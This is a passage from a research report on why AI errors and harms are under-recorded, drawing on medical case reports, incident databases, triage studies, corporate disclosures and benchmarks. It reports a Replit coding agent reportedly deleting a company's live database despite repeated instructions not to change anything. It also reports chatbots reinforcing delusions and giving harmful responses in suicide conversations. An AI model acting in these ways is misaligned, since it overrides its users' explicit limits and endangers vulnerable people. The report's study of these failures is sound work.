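Medicine has no counterpart to Charlotin's database. When a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, no judge rules on it in public. The record consists mainly of news stories, a few studies, and case reports, which are journal articles by doctors about a single patient. In one of the most widely covered cases, a man poisoned himself with bromide.

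### The man who gave up table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He told staff that he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal. Blood tests showed normal sodium but a chloride reading of 126 mmol/L, above the normal limit of 108. Bromide can produce this unusual combination because the standard laboratory test registers it as chloride. With help from Poison Control, the doctors concluded that the most likely cause was bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning. The condition was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide, but is now rare.

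Within a day the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

He explained what he had done only once he had started to recover. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride as a personal experiment. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

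The doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that the patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspected that the answer he read was about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

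The report came out on 5 August 2025, at least seven months after the man's hospital stay, and news outlets covered it within days. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* is fairly typical in tone. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* included a reply from OpenAI, which pointed to terms of service stating that its products are not for diagnosing or treating illness. The Guardian, Gizmodo and India's Firstpost also ran stories. A urology column in The Mining Journal (2025) retold the case with the patient named "Jerry" and some details changed. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) thought the AI angle had drawn attention away from the more interesting part, the patient's hallucinations.

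All of this coverage goes back to one patient. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166* correctly groups five reports, including the journal article, under a single entry. But according to its summary, ChatGPT allegedly suggested bromide to the man "without safety warnings". The detail about missing warnings comes from the doctors' own test, and nobody knows whether the man saw a warning.

### What one patient can prove

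Saying that ChatGPT poisoned this man involves three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Bromide almost certainly made him ill, given the level in his blood and his recovery. The claim that ChatGPT mentioned bromide as a substitute relies on his memory as he was coming out of a psychosis, although the doctors' test makes it believable. No one knows whether he would have stayed healthy without ChatGPT. He was already determined to avoid chloride, and a search engine might have led him to the same product. Doctors have reported other recent cases of bromism from supplements, sedatives and cough medicine ingredients.

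A case report like this can show that a harm is possible and how it might come about. A doctor who sees an unexplained chloride reading now has a reason to ask about chatbots. But the report cannot show how often the harm happens. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an OpenAI analysis which found that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, and one poisoning among them shows only that the rate is above zero.

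Most other case reports have an even weaker causal link, because no test for psychosis is comparable to measuring a patient's bromide level. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who developed new psychosis while using a chatbot, and caution that it remains unclear how many such cases are new illness and how many are an existing illness getting worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

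### Why so few medical errors reach a record

If a chatbot tells someone with early bowel cancer that the bleeding is probably haemorrhoids, a doctor may not find the tumour until a year later. By then the patient may have forgotten the chat, and the delay could equally be due to a waiting list, a hurried consultation or the patient's fear of the answer. No search can show which of these caused the delay, whereas a judge can establish in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist.

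Somebody must also mention the chatbot. The bromide patient mentioned it only after treatment, and might never have been asked the questions that revealed it if the blood test had been less unusual. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review about psychiatric patients, points out that some people admit using a chatbot but don't reveal what they told it. Some doctors have started to ask about chatbot use. Haxton (2026), in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk*, quotes a Sydney general practitioner who routinely checks whether patients consulted "Dr ChatGPT" before coming in.

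If the doctor learns of a failure, they record it in a confidential file. The company keeps the chat, and Reiter observes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that vendors treat such data as commercially sensitive, and that healthcare providers may also withhold information because they fear legal trouble or bad publicity.

The UK and many other countries require makers of drugs and medical devices to report harmful incidents with their products, but Reiter knows of no comparable requirement for chatbots. General-purpose chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, even when millions of people use them that way. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI says that even ChatGPT Health, its product for health questions, isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

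ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, nevertheless put misuse of AI chatbots first in its ranking of health technology hazards for 2026. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports an ECRI officer's remark that the top hazard isn't even a medical device. The ranking is an expert judgement based on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own testing, not a count of injuries. In ECRI's most detailed example, its staff tested a chatbot by asking whether they could place an electrode used in electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said yes, which could have led to burns in a real patient. The ranking is therefore reasonable as a warning, but it can't show that chatbots injure more people than, say, falsified medical products, which came third.

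### Who gets written up

Doctors write case reports when they think colleagues will learn something, so they don't write up most of what goes wrong. A case involving a nearly forgotten disease, a striking laboratory result and a chatbot was an obvious candidate, but a doctor would not write a report about a man who ate slightly too much salt on a chatbot's advice.

Psychiatric cases are also easier to notice because the conversation is often part of the illness. The patient talks about it, relatives notice it, and a clinician may read the transcript. In a missed diagnosis, the person reads a reassuring answer and takes no further action, so nothing brings the conversation to anyone else's attention.

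The user is badly placed to notice the mistake. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to give advice and rate their confidence in it. They underestimated the urgency of psychiatric emergencies 23 times, each time with high confidence. But they reported high confidence in almost 96% of all rated answers, so the rating did little to help tell good advice from bad.

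Needless worry caused by chatbots is even less likely to be documented. An internal medicine resident writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient who came in alarmed because a chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The doctor put it in context, which presumably settled the matter. Such visits may be common, but nobody reports the time doctors spend correcting the chatbot. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* mentions a warning from England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, that general practitioners increasingly begin consultations by "undoing" wrong information from AI.

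One way around the problem is to search medical records directly. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, said there were many more cases than these. He also thought that part of the increase in recorded cases over time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

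Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this isn't a rate of harm, because staff did not systematically ask about chatbots. Only 126 patients, or about 0.2%, had notes that mentioned a chatbot. But *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the general public in Germany and the UK, and of chatbot users in the United States, in which roughly a quarter to a half of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Some gap is expected because the Danish records begin before ChatGPT's release, but it is hard to believe that so few of these patients had used a chatbot.

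The OECD's AI incident monitor then listed the study as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to the monitor's automatic explanation, chatbot use directly led to worsening illness and even suicides, although the researchers had emphasised that they had not shown a direct causal relationship. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would count these 38 uncertain cases as one confirmed harm.

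### Side effects of drugs

Nobody has measured what share of chatbot harms goes unreported, but researchers have done so for drug side effects. The standard review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for side effects, for instance in hospitals, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not.

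At that rate, there are about 17 actual reactions for every report. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, which means 5.6 to 50 reactions per report. Two drugs with a hundred reports each could therefore differ ninefold in the number of people they harmed.

Severity makes a drug reaction more likely to be reported, but not reliably. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, it stayed at 95% even for serious ones. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital admissions with reports to the national scheme and found that underreporting appeared smaller when the patient died. But *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction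 in which the skin detaches, where 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

The share of harms that gets reported is probably even lower for chatbots than for drugs in most cases. Most drug reactions go unreported even though drugs have prescriptions, labelled packaging and an agency that collects reports. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports that underreporting was strongly related to what health professionals knew and believed about reporting. Most doctors have had little opportunity to form habits of reporting harm from chatbots. Deaths and bizarre injuries would be exceptions, because journalists look for them.

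### More reports, less harm per conversation?

The incident databases recorded a steep rise in self-harm cases involving chatbots between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether chatbots had become more dangerous. They defined harm as a US conversation about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it, whether or not an injury follows.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
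|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of conversations at risk | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

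Of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, six concern individual people, three are safety tests by researchers, and three are general stories about the problem. One of the general stories is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. After Mengesha and colleagues removed general stories and duplicates from the OECD's 77 matches, three cases remained.

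The estimate of the true numbers starts with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It assumes that this share held throughout both years and for every other chatbot, and multiplies it by the number of US users. That number was itself estimated from ChatGPT's user totals and web traffic, with gaps filled by interpolation. The estimated tripling of conversations at risk therefore comes entirely from growth in the number of users.

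The harmful share also comes from OpenAI, which had graded its models' responses. From OpenAI's charts, Mengesha and colleagues derived that about 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The whole improvement therefore came in the last five months of the year, after the release of GPT-5, and the evidence for it is the company's assessment of its own product. If the rate had actually stayed at 60%, there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations, three times as many.

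The absolute numbers are also doubtful because OpenAI graded the models on deliberately challenging conversations. Responses in ordinary ones were presumably better, so four million is probably too high. The fall in the rate could still be real if the exaggeration was similar in both years. The result is less certain to apply to Character.AI and similar services, which are popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable.

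Mengesha and colleagues report medium confidence. When they allowed for errors in each estimate, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both were rising, and a 32% probability of no clear answer. This modestly supports the view that chatbots became safer per conversation. The growing number of reports is a poor measure of the risk of each use, as it is with self-driving car crashes.

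### Testing ChatGPT Health

Researchers can test a chatbot on cases with known answers instead of waiting for reports. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and two days later a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, or advice on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, with and without examination findings such as vital signs or laboratory values. The team also varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that played the symptoms up or down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. They tested 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, which produced 960 responses.

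ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers, and in half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency.

ChatGPT Health made headlines for sending too few emergencies to hospital. It chose a level of care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. But all 64 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses to those right. Across all six scenarios, it underrated the emergency in 17%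 of responses.

ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of care in about 81% of the 960 responses, but Haxton, writing for Australian doctors, reported that its advice was inaccurate in more than half of the cases assessed. That figure, 52%, applied only to the original emergencies. Designed studies are also subject to selection when the press chooses which of their numbers to repeat.

The reviewers raised further objections in the published peer review file of Ramaswamy and colleagues. One pointed out that changing the patient's race or gender hardly altered the answers, so the study didn't really amount to 960 separate tests. Another doubted that consumers would write such orderly messages, or consult a chatbot in a true emergency instead of calling an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, clear information should make the task easier, so performance in real use was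 unlikely to be better.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original 60 descriptions to six other models, without varying race and other details. On the four emergency descriptions, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of cases with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages by choosing a letter, it was 21%.

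The advice in the free answers was less alarming than the 50% figure makes it sound. Every answer scored as a miss told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many added conditions for going to the emergency department at once. For example, the models told the diabetic patient to check their blood sugar and ketones and go if the values were high. Two of the six models also served as judges, which had to reduce each conditional plan to one letter and usually picked the second most urgent option. The physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

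Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of their paper that the test format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They withdrew this stronger claim after their larger experiment didn't support it. They also never tested ChatGPT Health. So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies, but the product still had difficulty with the asthma case, and six other models also had trouble with the version that lacked measurements.

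The study's most worrying finding received less attention. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis message when someone may be suicidal. For a patient who had thought of a method, it showed the message in all 16 variants without laboratory values and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them. A case report could not have revealed this, because it records only one version of a case, and the pattern appears only when versions with and without these measurements are compared.

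### A trial with real patients

Tests with invented patients can't show what happens when someone is frightened, forgets a symptom or ignores the advice. Reiter looked for trials of chatbot harm with real patients and found almost none. He describes one exception. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE at a Boston clinic. A hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if harm seemed possible.

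The physicians did not stop any of the conversations. They spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation had yet to happen. Only an observer told to watch would have recorded errors this small.

Eight weeks later, reviewers checked the patients' charts. For the 98 patients who had attended their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 88 cases, and its first suggestion had matched it in 55. In just over half of the cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so some of the final diagnoses used to judge AMIE may be wrong.

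Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean a great deal of harm at ChatGPT's scale. The trial also excluded emergencies, pregnant women and mental health complaints, and its patients had a doctor's appointment coming up, which made them safer than someone using a chatbot alone. Even in this safer setting, clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient.

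The errors in these studies differ from those in the case reports. Of the 480 responses in the ChatGPT Health test that had a single correct level, 119 were too cautious and 43 were not cautious enough. Of those 43, 28 came from the asthma scenario and only one from a psychiatric case. Someone who knew only the published anecdotes would have expected psychosis and poisoning, and would probably not have thought of asthma or of people with sore throats being sent to a doctor. But the low psychiatric count is not evidence that such harm is rare, because the test used single messages and the delusions in the psychiatric reports developed over long exchanges.

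## Which domains leave few public records?

Law has Charlotin's database and medicine has case reports, but most other fields depend on two general collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In principle, both cover failures of any kind, but they draw mainly on news reports, and journalists rarely write about a wrong figure in a budget or a mistranslated letter.

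### How the two databases fill up

Contributors send the AI Incident Database mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. Most of the top contributors come from civil society (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The database's founder, McGregor, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies and governments were also supposed to share their own records, but that after eight years this hasn't happened as he hoped.

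The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and if most of the articles' labels differ from the event's label, the event's label changes. Another model uses three articles to write a summary and add the industry and type of harm. The OECD plans to add court rulings, but for now the monitor includes a ruling only if the press covers it.

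By mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, up from the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Each entry has one or more industry tags, but the tags are a poor guide to where language models make mistakes. Of 17 entries dated 12 November, six are tagged government and defence, five digital security, three media, two finance and two education. The finance entries are about a cryptocurrency theft and the threat of cyberattacks. Both education entries are about suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korea, and could have been a single entry because they overlap so much. Only one of the 17 is about chatbots giving people wrong information. It reports a company's finding that three chatbots sometimes recommended fake or risky online shops.

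One day's news is a tiny sample, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) has a similar slant. MIT used a language model to classify the database's incidents and published charts of the results. About half of the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos, which imitate real people. In its report on spring 2026, the AIID acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the press (AI Incident Database, 2026). A high count for finance could therefore reflect criminals using AI to steal money rather than errors in a bank's own analysis.

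Sector counts also depend on who assigns the sectors. Paligo, a Swedish software company, sorted 1,406 incidents from the AI Incident Database by sector, using keywords wherever the database had no label (PPC Land, 2026).

### A study that became an incident

The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* covers research by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The researchers found that chatbots gave wrong diagnoses in more than 80% of cases when they had incomplete patient information. The entry mentions no patient who was harmed, but it is labeled as involving physical injury, and its automatically generated explanation goes from errors that "can cause harm" to "realized harm".

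As with the Danish study of psychiatric patients, the monitor recorded the research as one confirmed harm. Medicine gets such entries because hospitals and universities test chatbots on medical questions and newspapers report the results. If nobody runs comparable tests on consultants' slides or translated contracts, those fields get no such entries, however many errors the documents contain.

Press attention also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even while the number of reports about it rises.

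According to TIME, AIID reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports about people's interactions with AI, including "ChatGPT psychosis", rose. It also reports that malicious-use reports have grown eightfold since 2022. Misinformation reports probably fell because AI-generated misinformation had become too ordinary to be news, since it is hard to believe that there was less of it than in 2024. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute an earlier drop in the AIID's intake, in 2022, to limited data collection rather than a decline in incidents.

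### Heavy use, few records

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports by UK listed companies for passages about AI. The share of reports describing the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8% in 2020 to 45.2% in 2025. Among FTSE 100 companies, the largest listed in the UK, the share was 79.8%.

These figures could be too high, because in a test sample only 57% of the passages the model labelled as AI use actually described it. They could also be too low, since a company can use AI without mentioning it to shareholders, and many employees hide their use from the company. They also include older kinds of machine learning and don't show which tasks people give to chatbots. Still, AI is clearly common in business, and writing, translating, explaining and programming are among the most familiar uses of a chatbot.

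Most language model errors in consulting reports are never publicly disclosed. Each report goes to one client, often under a confidentiality agreement. If the client finds an invented source, the firm will usually correct it and perhaps lower the bill. The firm doesn't want to publicize the mistake, and the client may not want its board to know that it paid for the work.

In finance, it can be hard to tell whether an error caused a loss. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise a company's accounts, the summary leaves out a large debt, and the bank buys the shares. If the price then falls, the bank can easily attribute the loss to the market. If a colleague instead notices the missing debt before anyone trades, they can correct the summary, and the correction stays inside the bank.

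Fixing errors without recording them is even more common with ordinary internal documents, because most of them are drafts. Someone notices a wrong number on a slide just before a meeting and changes it. Unlike in court, no opponent is looking for mistakes, and nobody keeps the old version to study what went wrong.

Translation errors often go unnoticed because people use a translator when they can't read one of the two languages. A tenant who translates a landlord's letter and gets the wrong deadline has nothing to compare it with. When the tenant misses the deadline, the landlord will probably assume the tenant forgot. Contracts between companies are safer if each side has its own translator, but the two sides can settle any discrepancy privately.

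A student who learns something false from a chatbot may repeat it in an exam. The teacher marks the answer wrong and has no reason to suspect a chatbot, so the school records the error as the student's own. Schools do look for cheating and may punish it, which could explain why reporters cover cheating but not chatbots' bad explanations.

Programmers find many errors by running the code, and they fix most of these before anyone else sees the program. In a private project, the history of the fixes is private too. In public projects, outsiders can read the code and report security flaws. A few people produce much of this public record. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted came from one website, the security blog Embrace The Red, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Ten websites supplied half of the 336.

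The same registry lists a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A company that restored its database from a backup and told nobody would leave no public record of a similar failure.

### The Deloitte report

The Deloitte case is unusually well documented for consulting. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the firm to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for jobseekers on benefits. The department published the review on its website in July 2025 (Paoli, 2025), evidently without noticing that some of the sources were invented.

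Cyber Daily reports that Sydney academic Chris Rudge found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues, and that Paul Karp of The Australian Financial Review broke the story. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of problems. The department forwarded it to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released this correspondence under freedom-of-information law. The report had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, and Crawford had confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The journalist also objected that Deloitte had used Carney's article to support points about software design, when it argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

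AI's role took longer to establish. Deloitte apologised to the employment department and said the errors were limited to poorly transcribed citations and references. On 2 September it wrote to the Finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had not told it this and demanded the return of the final payment, which Deloitte repaid.

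In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Few firms admit so plainly that their first check failed.

The error became public partly because the report happened to reach a reader who knew the scholars in its footnotes. Rudge also had no business relationship with Deloitte to protect, a journalist took an interest, and the client was a public body that had to account for its spending and eventually release its letters. If the client had been a mining company, anyone there who spotted the problem could have asked for a corrected version without making the error public.

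Even this case mainly exposed errors that an outsider could look up. The department had separately agreed to let Deloitte use AI tools to help analyse computer code. Deloitte maintains that its findings were sound, and the letters contain no evidence that the code analysis was wrong, but Rudge could not have found any errors in that analysis from the footnotes.

### Why companies keep quiet

McGregor says companies don't contribute to the AIID because they fear lawsuits. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show that it caused harm, and their lawyers would demand to see any honest internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases waiting. Such trials give companies a reason not to keep a file of harms caused by their AI. McGregor says many companies instead collect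 complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "incident".

This is an argument about incentives, and McGregor gives no figures for how many companies don't disclose incidents. He advises in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would leave the incidents private.

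Other industries record their incidents much more completely. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Airport staff can report a dead bird without admitting a mistake. Wei and Heim also point out that a system for learning from errors works badly if the people reporting them expect fines, which makes it difficult to use the same system for punishment.

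Some companies have to disclose risks to their investors. *Whose Risks Count?* tests how well these disclosures match recorded incidents. It uses 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third database, and 18,229 filings to the US securities regulator by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. The researchers used language models to sort incidents and disclosed risks into 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings before and after the incident.

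| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The first row makes companies look more open than they are, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate output counts as a match even if the company never mentions the error that occurred. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those involving broader social harms such as disinformation. Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents in the "never" group fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

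Companies that built the AI system had warned of the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's system. Most banks, consultancies and schools are in the second group when their staff use a chatbot.

The study excludes companies that don't file with the regulator, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It also starts from incidents that had already reached a public database, so it can't show how many other incidents companies kept private. The law requires companies to disclose only risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a wrong paragraph in one client's report almost never meets that standard. It is therefore normal for a company not to disclose such an error, and this doesn't imply that it is hiding something.

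The British annual reports contain even less about actual harm. The model used by Jaworski and Sutton flagged seven of the 9,821 reports as describing an incident that AI had caused, but when the researchers read the passages, only four did. Of the 2025 reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, though just 4.3% gave concrete details of the risk and what the company was doing about it. Jaworski and Sutton conclude that the near-absence of harm from the reports almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often they happen.

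### What the reporting laws cover

Mengesha and colleagues describe three laws that require companies to report AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | In stages, with general-purpose models from August 2025 |
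| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similarly small group | Similar events | January 2027 |

Under the EU law, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. The law's high-risk category includes certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and education. Wei and Heim also cite China, where 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, even if the content is accurate.

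McGregor mentions an American bill, H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, that would define a much wider range of AI incidents and start with voluntary reporting. He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because companies already share data about those and object less to reporting them. This may be the most realistic way to start, but it would delay reporting of ordinary mistakes.

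The three laws probably would not cover an error like Deloitte's, because the invented references did not injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and no AI developer lost control of a model. The same goes for a student's wrong exam answer or a bug that a programmer fixes the next morning. Lowering the threshold enough to include such errors would flood the authorities with reports, and someone would still have to notice each error first.

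## How do benchmarks and studies decide where errors are found?

Researchers who test a model don't have to wait for someone to report an error, so their studies avoid most of the filters that keep mistakes out of public databases. But they still have to choose what to test. Testing is easiest where questions have agreed answers, data are public and experts are available to mark the results, and work on newsworthy topics is easier to publish. How error-prone a domain looks can therefore depend on how closely researchers have examined it.

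### Benchmarks go where marking is easy

Many studies use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. GPT-5 sorted the tasks by type of work, and its labels matched those of two human annotators about 90% of the time. The tasks are overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields that rely heavily on computers get very little testing.

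| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that, for convenience, benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to describe and have results a computer can check. A computer can run tests on a program, but there is no similar test for a plan to reorganise a company. Fabricated citations are prominent in court records for a similar reason, as they are easy to check, so benchmarks and incident records probably miss some of the same kinds of error.

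The legal figure understates how much models are tested on law, because Wang and colleagues included only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser. Most legal tests are questions and answers.

Some designers choose tasks for their economic value. *JobBench* (2026) criticises this approach and uses tasks that experts say they want to delegate. Neither rule is designed to find the tasks where errors would be hardest to notice. Specialists sometimes write a test for their own field, as in *PS-HalluBench* (2026), which put 200 questions about electrical power systems to ten models. Until someone writes such a test, a field may have no measured error rate.

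### Medicine: many studies, few real patients

Language models in health care are widely studied. In *Mapping the generative era*, Peng, Tuo and colleagues (2026) counted 2,226 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, nearly all published since 2023. US researchers contributed to 967 of them.

Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 early evaluations of language models in healthcare for the medical journal JAMA in 2025. According to Knott, Krebs and Kerscher's *Large language models in healthcare quality management* (2026), only 5% used real patient data. Of the 519 evaluations, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness, and 1.2% measured calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Billing codes and prescriptions were the subject of one study each (0.2%). Prescription errors can injure patients directly, but a single study can't establish how often models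 make them.

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 also found uneven coverage. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 247 studies from a January 2025 search. Internal medicine accounted for 23.1%, surgery for 16.2% and radiology for 14.2%. Psychiatry had seven studies and general practice had three, although some studies of everyday complaints may have been counted under internal medicine. Psychiatric harm features heavily in the case reports, but these evaluations offer little evidence of how common it is.

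Only two of the 247 studies measured privacy protection, and none measured security. Matsuoka and colleagues stress that this is a gap in reporting, not evidence of poor performance. It is not evidence of good performance either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised data track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

Coverage also depends on how reviewers label the studies. Matsuoka and colleagues classified 37.7% of the studies they reviewed as measuring fairness and inclusiveness, more than twice the share for fairness in Bedi's review. But their keywords for this category include "concise" and "comprehensive", which have little to do with whether a model treats different groups of patients equally.

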